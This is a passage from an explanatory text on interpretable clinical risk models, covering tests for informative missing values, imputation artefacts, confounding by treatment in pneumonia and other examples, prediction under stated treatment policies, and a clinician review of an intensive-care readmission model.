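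The AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because the dip leads to correct predictions for most patients. The remedy is to give missing ratios their own code, such as −1, and retrain the model. If the missing values have already been filled in, one can often identify them by looking for patients whose value equals the mean to the last decimal place.

### Testing the missing-value bin

Once missing values have their own code, an EBM gives them their own bin, and Chen and colleagues test that bin's score. As a lookup table, a shape function is a sum over bins:

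$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_k \theta_{j,k}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_j \text{ falls in bin } k\}$$

Here $\theta_{j,k}$ is the score of bin $k$. Written this way, the EBM has the form of a logistic regression with one coefficient per bin. If values are missing completely at random, patients without a reading are a fair sample of everyone, and their expected score is the average, which centring has set to zero. The null hypothesis is therefore $\theta_{j,k} = 0$ for the missing-value bin. The Wald test divides the estimate by its standard error,

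$$\sqrt{W} = \frac{\hat\theta_{j,k}}{SE(\hat\theta_{j,k})},$$

and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Values beyond about ±1.96 reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. For bilirubin in the intensive-care data, with missing values coded as −5, the test rejected it.

Chen and colleagues compared this with the standard test, Little's test, which checks whether patients with different patterns of missing values have different averages on their recorded values. They deleted some of the ages from the MIMIC-II data, in which every patient has an age. In 200 datasets they deleted ages at random, and in another 200 they made the deletions depend on the patient's other features plus some noise. The table gives the share of datasets in which each test rejected "missing completely at random".

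| Deletion and test | 10% of ages deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Little's test | 3.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Random, EBM test | 8.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Dependent on other features, Little's test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dependent on other features, EBM test | 91.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

Chen and colleagues are generous to their EBM test in concluding that it recognizes random gaps more reliably than Little's test when 20% or 30% of values are missing. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, and Little's test does so, within the error expected from 200 datasets. The EBM test is overcautious at those rates of missingness, and it misses about a tenth of the real patterns, while Little's test misses none.

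The EBM test is more useful than Little's test for inspecting a model because it shows, for each feature, whether a missing value changes predicted risk after the model accounts for the other features. Little's test gives only one result for the whole dataset. An EBM score near zero shows that missing values in that feature have little bearing on this outcome, but it doesn't prove that they are missing at random.

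A rejection doesn't explain why the values are missing, so Chen and colleagues also train a second EBM to predict whether a value is missing, using all the other features and the original outcome. In MIMIC-II, the AUC of these models was above 0.84 for seven of the nine features with missing values. For sodium it was about 0.98, and the strongest predictor was a missing bilirubin, which added 0.93 to the score. Any recorded bilirubin, high or low, subtracted 0.4. This is because the comprehensive blood panel includes both measurements, while the basic panel includes sodium but not bilirubin. A missing urea was more likely when the patient's temperature was between 36 and 37.5°C, which suggests that doctors skip the test in patients without a fever.

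### Finding a fill-in value by its spike

Developers often receive data in which someone else has already filled in the missing values. Chen and colleagues' second method looks for the spike this can leave in a feature's curve. Filling gaps with the mean or median doesn't change that mean or median, so the suspect bin is always the one that contains its current value. The method then has to distinguish an abnormal spike in that bin from the curve's usual jaggedness.

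Take a bin $k$ with score $f_k$ and width $h_k$. The slope from its centre to the centre of the next bin is

$$s_k = \frac{2\,(f_{k+1}-f_k)}{h_k+h_{k+1}}$$

From these slopes they compute a second difference, which measures how sharply the curve bends:

$$f''_k \approx \frac{2\,(s_k - s_{k-1})}{h_{k-1} + 2h_k + h_{k+1}}$$

The bracket in the numerator is the slope leaving the bin minus the slope entering it. On a steady incline the two cancel. At the bottom of a narrow dip, the entering slope is steeply negative and the leaving slope is steeply positive, so the difference is large. The program evaluates the formula for every bin except the first and last on each curve. It then passes the results to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data at random and scores points as more anomalous if they take fewer splits to separate from the rest. The threshold is set so that about 5% of bins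 count as outliers. If the bin containing the mean is an outlier, the program reports a potentially harmful imputation.

On MIMIC-II with mean imputation, the program flagged 4 of 13 continuous features. We would expect it to flag fewer than one if the bins containing the means were no more likely than other bins to be outliers. It flagged no features without missing values. One of the four was heart rate, whose spike was so small that Chen and colleagues had missed it on visual inspection.

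They do not report how many harmful imputations the program missed, but its design suggests where to expect some. Because the formula divides by bin width, a feature with a narrow numerical range, such as pH, will produce larger second differences than a feature with values in the hundreds, unless someone rescales them first. The program also checks only for the overall mean or median, so it would miss imputed values calculated separately for men and women.

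### Filling in with forests and neighbours

More sophisticated imputation removes the spike but can make the underlying problem worse. Chen and colleagues tried two such methods on MIMIC-II. MissForest first fills each gap with the feature's mean, then trains a random forest to predict each incomplete feature from the others, and repeats this until the filled-in values settle. Nearest-neighbour imputation fills each gap with the average value from the patients most similar on the recorded features.

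Both methods learn from patients with a recorded ratio, and in these data doctors measured the ratio when they were worried. The imputed values were therefore too low, and they were spread over the range from 0 to 800. This mixed healthy patients with sick ones along most of the curve and lowered the predicted risk for patients with poor lung function, whereas mean imputation had done this at a single point. The damage is also harder to see, because a curve that is too low everywhere has no dip for a reader or the spike detector to find.

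The size of the error in the filled-in values is less certain. Chen and colleagues take ratios near 1000 as healthy, which looks too high, because an arterial oxygen pressure of about 100 mmHg in someone breathing ordinary air (21% oxygen) gives a ratio of about 480. Their main point doesn't depend on this figure, because they also directly compared the risk of patients with filled-in and recorded values. Before training, they added an offset (the feature's maximum plus one) to every filled-in value, so that filled-in and recorded values fell in separate parts of the curve. They removed the offset when plotting, which put both curves on the same axis. Patients with a filled-in ratio had a much lower risk than patients with the same ratio on record.

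For urea, both methods left many small spikes along the curve. The offset plot again showed that the two groups differed in risk, so the curve jumped wherever filled-in values clustered. A smooth spline would have hidden these spikes but still mixed the two groups.

### Choosing a code when testing habits may change

Developers can handle a missing value in three main ways: give it a category of its own, add an indicator (a separate yes-or-no feature for whether staff took the measurement), or fill it in. In an EBM the first two are nearly equivalent, because the missing-value bin can take any score. But the separate category is easier to read, because with an indicator and a filled-in mean, training can split the effect of a missing value between the indicator's term and a dip in the feature's curve at the mean.

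Values missing for different reasons need different codes. Chen and colleagues give an example from American birth records for 2013, where the father's education could be missing because he declined to answer or because the area still used a 1989 form without the question. Infants whose fathers declined to answer had a slightly higher risk of death than average, while infants from areas using the old form had a slightly lower risk, so a single code would have averaged the two.

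Keeping information about which values are missing usually improves predictions, as long as testing habits stay the same. In the simulations in *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), predictions that used this information had lower error whenever the missingness was informative. Sim and colleagues found the same with real patients. Their model using vital signs and age had an AUC of 0.831, which rose to 0.849 when they added a flag for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests. They also tested a commercial early-warning score that replaces missing results with normal values. Its AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.827 when they used a statistical imputation method instead. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the score was designed to use normal values for missing results and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

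The benefit of a missingness indicator can disappear when doctors' testing habits change. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients with one measurable predictor. Doctors skipped the measurement in about half of them, partly because of an unrecorded patient characteristic. He trained one model with an indicator and another with multiple imputation, which fills gaps with random draws based on the other variables. He then applied both to new patients under different testing habits. With complete data throughout, the AUC was 0.663.

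| Testing habits when the model is in use | AUC with indicator | AUC with multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Every patient tested | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half tested | 0.541 | 0.663 |
| Nobody tested | 0.500 | not possible |

The indicator model did best when doctors ordered tests as they had in the training data. It did much worse when testing became random, because it still assigned untested patients a low risk, and when nobody was tested it could only give everyone the same risk. When everyone was tested, its AUC was no worse than that of a model built on complete data, but its predicted risks were about 10 percentage points too high on average. Something similar would happen to the pneumonia model if nurses began to enter normal heart rates. Multiple imputation looks stable here, but probably more stable than it would be in practice. Groenwold's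 imputation used the outcome, and an AUC that doesn't drop when half the values are missing suggests that it used the outcome for the new patients too, which is impossible in real use because the outcome isn't known yet.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked out when a missing-value indicator is safe. If the model can see which values are missing, and values go missing either at random or for reasons that depend only on features that are always recorded, the best predictor stays the same when the rate of missingness changes. Groenwold's simulation violates the condition on why values go missing, because the doctors acted on something outside the record. Many real decisions to order a test violate it too.

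Without an indicator for missing values, even random gaps can ruin a model. Zhou and colleagues give the case of two features that are copies of each other. If the training hospital almost always records only the second, the model puts all its weight on that one, and at a hospital that records only the first, it does no better than predicting the average for everyone. In a slightly more complex example, the model does far worse than that. They also found records that could plausibly lead to such a failure. A regional healthcare provider had marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, when the true share in the region was at least 75.7%. A zero in those records could mean "unvaccinated" or "vaccinated elsewhere", and a new question on the intake form would suddenly change the data without any change in patients' health.

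Imputation also requires missing values to be handled consistently from training to use. Tsvetanova and colleagues compared several ways of handling missing values in a logistic regression across 600 simulated scenarios, which varied, among other things, how many values were missing and why. If the hospital will impute missing values when it uses the model, the developers need to use the same method in training and validation, or the predicted risks will be inaccurate and the validation figures biased. If the hospital will require every value, multiple imputation that includes the outcome is the best choice for development. However, no method gave unbiased results when missingness depended on both the missing value and the outcome. Refitting the imputation to new data after recording habits had changed helped only partly.

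More recent work tries to train models that tolerate such changes. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses "clinical presence shift" to mean a change in what staff record, and when, while the patients stay the same. One approach is to create artificial gaps in the data during training. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that this improved survival predictions from genomic data, even for groups of patients without gaps. *MIRRAMS* (2025) warns that it can do harm if the artificial gaps differ too much from those the model will meet. In an EBM, artificial gaps would place some sick patients in the missing category and move that category's score towards the average. The model would then depend less on current recording habits, but would be somewhat less accurate while those habits last.

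Using the model may also change doctors' test-ordering habits. Groenwold notes that doctors who know that a missing test counts as a good sign may start to order it for different reasons, so a missing result would no longer mean what it did in the training data. He thinks this is less likely when the record system calculates the score in the background than when doctors have a chart of its predictors. An intelligible model is closer to the second case because doctors can see how it uses its predictors. A hospital can watch for the change by comparing each feature's monthly share of missing values with its share in the training data.

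## Testing whether a suspicious pattern is real and whether it matters

By this stage, a developer has a list of odd curves and at least two possible explanations for each. Refitting the model in various ways will rule out some of those explanations, but it can't test the ones that concern what doctors did for the patients.

### A check for each explanation

Caruana and colleagues offered five explanations for details such as the jump in pneumonia risk at age 67, and each needs a different check.

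| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Refit on patients who played no part in the first fit | The detail disappears |
| Correlation with other features | Refit without those features | The detail changes greatly or reverses |
| Interaction with other features | Fit subgroups separately | The detail appears in only some of them |
| Something nobody measured | Split by year or site, and read charts and protocols | The detail comes and goes with a local practice |
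| A real phenomenon | Look where the proposed cause is absent | The detail is absent there too |

New patients provide the best test of overfitting. Without them, the developer can split the existing patients into two halves and look for the pattern in each. This is stricter than the bagging behind the error bars, because resamples of the same patients will usually repeat a chance cluster of deaths. But halving the data raises the standard error by about 41%. A jump of 2.5 standard errors in the full data would average 1.8 in each half, so a real jump can easily seem to vanish from one of them. Readers are also more likely to notice a jump that chance has enlarged, so even a real one will tend to be smaller in new data.

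A developer can check whether the correlation between any two features explains a pattern by removing one of them and retraining the model. If the asthma term stays about the same size without chronic lung disease in the model, the overlap between the two diagnoses doesn't explain it. Curves shift a little after any retraining, so only a large change suggests that the overlap contributes to the pattern.

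A quick way to check for interactions before fitting subgroups is to compare a model that scores each feature separately with one that can combine features freely. Chang and colleagues trained their EBMs without interaction terms. On the pneumonia data, a random forest did no better than the EBM (an AUC of 0.845 against 0.853), which gives little sign of important interactions. On the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, the forest did better (0.860 against 0.834), so some of the single-feature curves for those patients are probably averages over groups with different risks.

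Checking for the effects of unmeasured variables takes more work. Caruana advises comparing the graphs with ones from other years, and having data scientists and medical experts do "detective work" on anomalies together. Someone could review the medical charts of a few dozen patients on either side of a jump in a graph and note what staff did between the measurement and the outcome. The protocols in force at the time show what staff were supposed to do.

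Hidden causes other than treatment can also reverse a curve. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes two. One is the way patients are selected into the data. Several models built on heart patients link obesity to lower mortality. Obesity is a major cause of heart problems, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have some other cause, perhaps a genetic one, that may be more dangerous. Because the data include only heart patients, obesity becomes a marker for the absence of a more dangerous cause. Refitting the model on the same patients would not reveal this, because the data include no people without heart problems for comparison.

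The other case is a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so that term may have absorbed part of the harm from smoking. Policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people, although the researchers had warned against reading the model causally. Refitting this model without respiratory disease would at least show how much the smoking term depends on it.

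Eliminating the other four explanations is weak evidence for a real phenomenon, because a developer can never list every unmeasured variable. A better test is to work out what else would be true if the phenomenon were real. For example, if retirement causes the jump at 67, the jump should appear at around 60 in a country where people retire at 60, and it should be weaker among people who had stopped working years earlier.

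### Equally accurate learners, different curves

Refitting with another kind of GAM tests whether a pattern comes from the data or from the fitting method. Chang and colleagues found that the leading methods had nearly equal AUCs but could produce very different curves. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, the curve from the fused lasso additive model (FLAM) showed no effect of length of stay on the risk of reoffending, while the curve from a spline showed risk rising strongly with it. The AUC was 0.742 for FLAM and 0.743 for the spline. FLAM produces flat stretches because it penalizes differences between neighbouring values.

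The methods differed in which artefacts they showed in the intensive-care data. The EBM and FLAM both showed the sharp drop in risk at the mean P/F ratio, the value used to fill in missing ones. The spline could not fit such a narrow drop, so it bent the curve between about 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. Only the tree-based models showed the blood pressure dips, which FLAM and the spline both missed.

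A feature of the curve that appears with both a smooth method and a jumpy, tree-based one is probably in the data, because the two will rarely produce the same false pattern. If only tree-based methods show it, it could be real or an artifact of those methods. Agreement between two tree-based methods is therefore weaker evidence. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, each method recovered the true curves better when a model of its own kind had generated the outcomes.

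The same simulations help in choosing the second method. In the worst case, FLAM averaged 54 on the 0-to-100 scale and a GAM built with the XGBoost package averaged 52, both recovering the known curves much better than EBMs or splines. FLAM is the more independent check on an EBM because it doesn't use trees. Splines often ranked well on accuracy but badly on recovering the curves, so a high AUC was least informative for them.

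Smoothness makes no difference for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, but a greedy method may still flatten the term. A flat term in the second model is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a suspicious pattern in the first.

A term can also have little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on accuracy for the patients it concerns. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the EBM for criminal defendants, the prediction loss rose by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants. The 6% is very uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants. Census data on income gave firmer evidence because the group was larger. The greedy version of the EBM, which gave race little weight, had a loss 5% higher than the standard version overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was listed as "other". A developer who wants to know whether the asthma term matters should therefore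 measure its effect among patients with asthma.

### Why the records can't settle confounding by treatment

An invented example shows why all these checks can fail. Suppose asthmatics with pneumonia die 20% of the time with ordinary care and 5% of the time with early intensive care. Suppose also that 95% of them get intensive care, and everyone else gets ordinary care.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
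|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, early intensive care | 950 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All asthmatics | 1,000 | 57.5 | 5.75% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

A model that doesn't include treatment learns the average over both kinds of care. If $\pi$ is the share of asthmatics who get early intensive care, $p_1$ their death rate with it and $p_0$ their death rate without it, then

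$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \pi p_1 + (1-\pi)\,p_0 = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.0575$$

Asthmatics' log-odds are 0.71 lower than other patients'. If everyone had ordinary care, they would be 0.70 higher, so the learned term has almost exactly the right size but the wrong sign.

The sign of the asthma term depends on $\pi$, the share of asthmatics who get early intensive care. If that share were 60%, asthmatics would die at the same 11% rate as everyone else and the term would be zero. With a smaller share, it would be positive. At a hospital that treated 80% of its asthmatics this way, 8% of them would die, and the term would be negative. A term that is less negative at hospitals where doctors treat less aggressively therefore points to confounding by treatment. But those hospitals may also have different patients, and if every hospital follows the same guideline,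 the term will look the same everywhere.

If the records do show who got which care, the risk under ordinary care can be estimated from only 50 of the 1,000 asthmatics. Even if doctors had chosen those 50 at random, ten deaths among them would be consistent with a true death rate anywhere from about 10% to 34%.

The larger problem is that doctors don't assign intensive care at random. In a hypothetical second hospital, early intensive care makes no difference. Of its 1,000 asthmatics, 950 have mild pneumonia and receive intensive care, but 5% of them would die with or without it. The other 50 are too frail for intensive care, and 20% of them die. This hospital's table is identical to the first one's, but its asthmatics would have a death rate of 5.75% under ordinary care, so the asthma term is correct. Unless someone recorded frailty, resampling the data, changing the learner or checking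 subgroups will give the same results for both hospitals.

Without an assumption about how doctors chose who went to intensive care, the records barely narrow down what the death rate of asthmatics would be under ordinary care. Ten of the 50 patients who received ordinary care died. The 950 intensive-care patients might all have survived or all have died under ordinary care, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 1% and 96%.

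Adding treatment to the model as a feature doesn't solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a risk of 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%, but stopping the drug is very unlikely to lower her actual risk. People who take it probably have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model.

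Fitting the model only to people who didn't take the drug would produce about the same 11%, because those people were already healthier. Developers often restrict their data this way. In a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs, every study included only patients who had received it. Even so, the stated main purpose of eleven of these studies was to inform the decision to start ECMO.

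### Predicting risk under a stated treatment policy

An alternative is to decide, before fitting a model, what care the predicted risk should assume patients will receive. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) show how much this choice matters with data from 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. These are the ten-year figures for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis.

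| Risk within ten years | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants as usual | 43% |
| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |

The model used only age and type of dialysis and was never meant for use on patients, but all four rows are legitimate answers to "what is this patient's risk?". An ordinary risk model, including the pneumonia EBM, estimates the risk in the second row. Only the first row helps decide whether to transplant, because the others assume that doctors will keep allocating transplants as before.

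The last row matters for pneumonia too, because some models predict death or intensive care as a single outcome. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of COVID-19 models, points out that such models assign a high risk to patients whom doctors already prioritized for intensive care. In the invented example, 96% of asthmatics would have this combined outcome. The asthma term would become strongly positive, which looks medically sensible but would still reflect past treatment decisions.

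For the pneumonia decision, let $A=1$ mean early intensive care and $A=0$ ordinary care, and let $Y(0)$ be the outcome a patient would have under ordinary care, whatever care the patient in fact received. The usual model estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, where $X$ stands for the patient's features. The admission decision needs $P(Y(0)=1 \mid X)$. If $L$ stands for any further variables that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, then

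$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid X) = \sum_{l} P(Y=1 \mid A=0, X, L=l)\,P(L=l \mid X)$$

The developer finds the death rate under ordinary care at each level of $L$, then averages these rates, weighting each level by its share of all patients with those features. The equation holds under three assumptions.

- *Exchangeability* means that among patients with the same $X$ and $L$, those who got ordinary care had the same underlying risk as those who did not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this can fail when decisions drew on something unmeasured, such as a person's own assessment of the case. A doctor who judges by a patient's breathing creates exactly this problem.
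- *Consistency* means that patients who did get ordinary care had the outcome they would have under the policy. If "ordinary care" means a monitored bed in one hospital and a bed on a general ward in another, the predicted risk has no clear meaning.
- *Positivity* means that some patients of every kind got ordinary care. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* describes this as the only one of the assumptions that data can test.

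The pneumonia data fail the positivity test for the decision the original project was meant to support, because every patient was in hospital. No statistical method can make up for the lack of patients treated at home.

Where there is some overlap, a common method weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the care they received. An asthmatic in the example had a 5% chance of ordinary care, so each of the 50 who got it counts 20 times. Their ten deaths become 200 in a weighted group of 1,000, which gives the correct 20%. One death more or less would move the estimate by two percentage points. At the second hospital, the same calculation also gives 20%, but the right answer is 5.75%. The estimate is wrong because the doctors acted on frailty, which nobody recorded.

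A developer can also take the treatment effect from outside the data. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) found that some methods add effects from clinical trials to an observational model, while others estimate everything from observational data. Suppose a trial had found that early intensive care multiplies an asthmatic's odds of death by 0.21. A developer could take the 5% death rate of the treated patients, divide their odds by 0.21 and estimate a 20% death rate without that care. But such a trial is unlikely. Caruana and colleagues note that randomizing care to obtain unbiased data is usually unethical, and withholding intensive care from asthmatics clearly would be. Errors in a borrowed effect also carry over into the model's predictions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) lists the quality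 of the causal estimates used in such a model as its first limitation.

Recent guidance recommends that developers write the policy down. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) lists what to include: the treatment options and how long they last, the outcome and the period it covers, and the features that describe the patient. For pneumonia, the description might read "death within 30 days if the patient goes home with oral antibiotics, given age, history and findings on arrival". Van Geloven and colleagues' 2025 article adds the population the model is for. The article's preprint, *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), proposes including such a description in TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for prediction models, and PROBAST, a tool for judging their risk of bias. The description is needed because both documents present treatment decisions as a purpose of these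 models, in passages quoted in *Prediction under interventions* (van Geloven, 2024).

### One curve, two uses

In the invented example, as Caruana argued, the asthma term suits an insurer but not a hospital deciding whom to admit. An insurer that expects the 1,000 asthmatics to keep receiving the same care would correctly forecast 57 or 58 deaths. If someone had "corrected" the asthma term to +0.70, the insurer would forecast 200. A hospital that used the unedited term to move the asthmatics to ordinary care would also expect 57 or 58 deaths, but 200 patients would die.

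The insurer's forecast is safe only while hospitals don't act on the model. If they do, care changes and the old predictions are no longer accurate, for insurers as well as doctors. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox. They see the same weakness in QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. A patient may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug the doctor is considering withholding.

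Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, dispute an article's conclusion that models without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful, calling it "overstated and misleading". They argue that a prediction model exists to estimate the probability of an outcome from a set of features, whether or not those features cause it. This is a fair defence of forecasts, and of uses such as planning care or preparing a family for bad news. It doesn't apply to the asthma term in an admission model, where a low score leads directly to less care.

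A developer can test whether a suspicious term matters for a given use by counting the decisions it changes. In the refitted pneumonia data, the asthma effect was about −0.22. Suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%. The asthma term alone would move an asthmatic below the cut-off if their other features gave a risk between 5% and 6.2%. If many asthmatics are in that range, the term is dangerous. If the score only sets the order in which a pharmacist reviews charts, the same term may do little harm.

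### Removing a pattern that is true

A reviewer who distrusts surprising curves can also delete a correct one. In the readmission model, for example, the low predicted risk for patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits a year looks as wrong as the asthma term, but many of these patients are on dialysis and doctors already see them every week. If an editor forced the curve to keep rising, the model would rank many dialysis patients among those most likely to be readmitted, and a follow-up programme might then give them some of its limited places.

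The dialysis and asthma patterns both arise because regular or early care keeps the risk low, but they should be handled differently. Nobody will stop a patient's dialysis because of a low readmission score, so the care that produced the pattern will continue. A low pneumonia score, however, could lead clinicians to withhold the care that protected asthmatics. The reviewer therefore has to ask both whether a pattern comes from treatment and whether decisions based on the score would change that treatment.

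The drop in pneumonia risk after age 100 is harder to judge. In his slides, Caruana repairs it by forcing predicted risk never to fall with age. If the drop reflects unusually robust people and not overfitting, this repair overstates the risk for the oldest patients. The pneumonia data include too few of them to tell which explanation is right, though a larger dataset on centenarians might be enough.

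When the evidence doesn't settle the question, the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. If the invented example describes the first hospital, keeping the asthma term and acting on it would cause about 142 extra deaths per 1,000 asthmatics. If it describes the second, changing the term would admit patients who didn't need a hospital bed. Unnecessary admissions also do harm because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, hospitals are dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, and low-risk patients are safer at home. But this harm is much smaller, which justifies removing the protective effect of asthma from an admission model without proof of its cause. The chest pain term is less clear. If it records a symptom of a milder pneumonia, the lower risk is real and would also apply to patients treated at home, so the hospitals' definition of the variable should be checked before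 the term is deleted.

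## Reviewing the whole model with clinicians

Testing suspicious curves one by one leaves the rest of the model unexamined. Before a hospital uses the model, people who know the patients and people who know the data have to go through every term and decide whether to keep it. A team at University Hospital Münster in Germany did this for an EBM that predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will return, or die, within three days. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the review in enough detail to show where it worked and where it didn't.

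### Cutting the model to a reviewable size

The developers had records of 15,589 intensive-care stays between 2006 and 2019. In 891 of them (5.7%), the patient returned or died within three days. An EBM can't take a series of readings as input, so the developers summarized each repeatedly measured variable by its median, minimum, maximum, trend and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the readings) over three time windows. One blood test could therefore produce 15 features, and the 169 variables became 1,423 features.

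That is too many curves for people to read. The developers set a limit of 80 single-feature terms and 20 interaction terms, and selected terms by importance, measured as a term's average absolute contribution to the log-odds. They kept 80 single-feature terms and five interactions.

Reviewing these 85 terms took four hours, or just under three minutes each. At that pace, all 1,423 features would take about 67 hours, and the 56 terms of the 2015 pneumonia model would take about two and a half hours. Limiting the number of terms makes a review possible, but it may discard a confounder that reviewers need to recognize a misleading curve.

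### Four reasons to remove a term

Three people reviewed the model together: a senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four problems that could justify removing a term. For each term, they first agreed on what its curve showed, then decided whether the term had any of these problems and, if so, whether the problem was serious enough to remove the term.

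| Problem | Terms that had it | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects a disparity in care that the model should not reproduce | 0 | 0 |
| Contains an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear interpretation | 17 | 10 |

The reviewers found problems in 33 terms, some of which had more than one. They removed 18 terms and kept the other 15. The zero in the first row is weak evidence that the model was fair, because patients' sex was not among the selected features and most of the terms describe blood tests, vital signs and treatments, where unequal care would be hard to recognize.

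The clearest success involved the partial thromboplastin time, the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot. One curve gave a lower risk to patients whose highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The reviewers recognized from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure since 2019. The dip in risk came from the old procedure for heart surgery patients, so it would not hold for future patients. Nobody had raised this problem before the review, and the reviewers removed all five terms based on the test.

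The reviewers also removed all five interaction terms, which ranked as the model's top five terms on the developers' measure of importance. One combined age with the three-day variability of base excess, a measure of the blood's acid-base balance. Clinicians don't normally combine these two facts, and although the reviewers could read the heat map, they couldn't say what the pattern meant for a patient. Adding the interactions had made the model less accurate on held-out patients, so their high ranking was not evidence that they were useful.

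### Whether the review improved the model

Because so few patients returned or died, Hegselmann and colleagues relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who do return or die, and recall is the share of all such patients whom the model flags. The PR-AUC averages precision over every level of recall, and a model that ranked patients at random would score about 0.057 on this data. The table gives results on held-out patients from the most recent period, with standard deviations across five time-based splits of the data.

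| Model | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, all 1,423 features | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| EBM, 80 single-feature terms | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| EBM, 85 terms, as reviewed | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| EBM, 67 terms, after review | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient boosting (black box), 1,423 features | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.665 ± 0.036 |

Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that the review improved performance, but this is true only in comparison with the 85-term model. The final model had a lower PR-AUC and a higher AUC than the model that used all the features. It scored lower than the 80-term model on both measures, though only slightly lower on AUC.

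Comparison with the 80-term model gives the best idea of what the clinicians' judgement of individual curves contributed. EBM software fits interactions last, so deleting all five should roughly restore the 80-term model. Deleting them accounts for the whole gain in AUC, and a developer could have done it without clinicians by comparing the models with and without interactions. Removing the other 13 terms then lowered the PR-AUC by 0.011 and the AUC by 0.001, both well within the spread between splits. An average year in these data has only about 64 readmissions or deaths, too few to measure such small differences.

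The review therefore caused little or no measurable loss of accuracy, and the final model did about as well as the black box. The review was meant to remove patterns that are true of past patients but mislead when the model is used, so better accuracy would be the wrong test of it.

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested their approach on 19,108 stays from the American MIMIC-IV database, where the EBM reached an AUC of 0.760 and gradient boosting 0.772. They first retrained both models on the American data, so the test shows that the chosen features are useful in another hospital when a developer fits new curves to them, but not how the reviewed curves from Münster would perform there. The new curves could also contain new artefacts that no clinician had looked for.

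### Where the reviewers struggled

The reviewers struggled to decide which terms to remove, because most terms partly met at least one of the four criteria. They settled on removing a term if its problem was clear and affected many patients. They considered this rule vague and expected other reviewers to often decide differently. The rule also does little to protect small groups, since a term that endangers 2% of patients could stay in the model.

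The reviewers noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. Such explanations can easily mislead. For example, patterns similar to the blood pressure dips in the MIMIC-II data also appeared in simulated data that had no treatment thresholds. The reviewers kept an unexplained peak at 60 in the Münster age curve, even though round numbers like this often reflect human rules.

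They also trusted the model more on terms they understood less. They could argue for removing a curve that was plainly wrong, but when a curve was obscure, they were inclined to assume the algorithm had found something useful. Seven of the 17 terms they couldn't interpret stayed in the model.

The features caused part of the trouble. Clinicians judge a patient from many measurements and the whole history of the illness, so they found it unnatural to consider one number from a fixed period before discharge. Trends and interquartile ranges were especially hard to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose features they can interpret before anyone trains the model.

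*Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in Glasgow that used a model to predict readmission within 90 days for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The model was a black box, so the data scientists showed clinicians estimates of how each feature affected its predictions. The clinicians were surprised that patients with longer hospital stays had a lower predicted risk.

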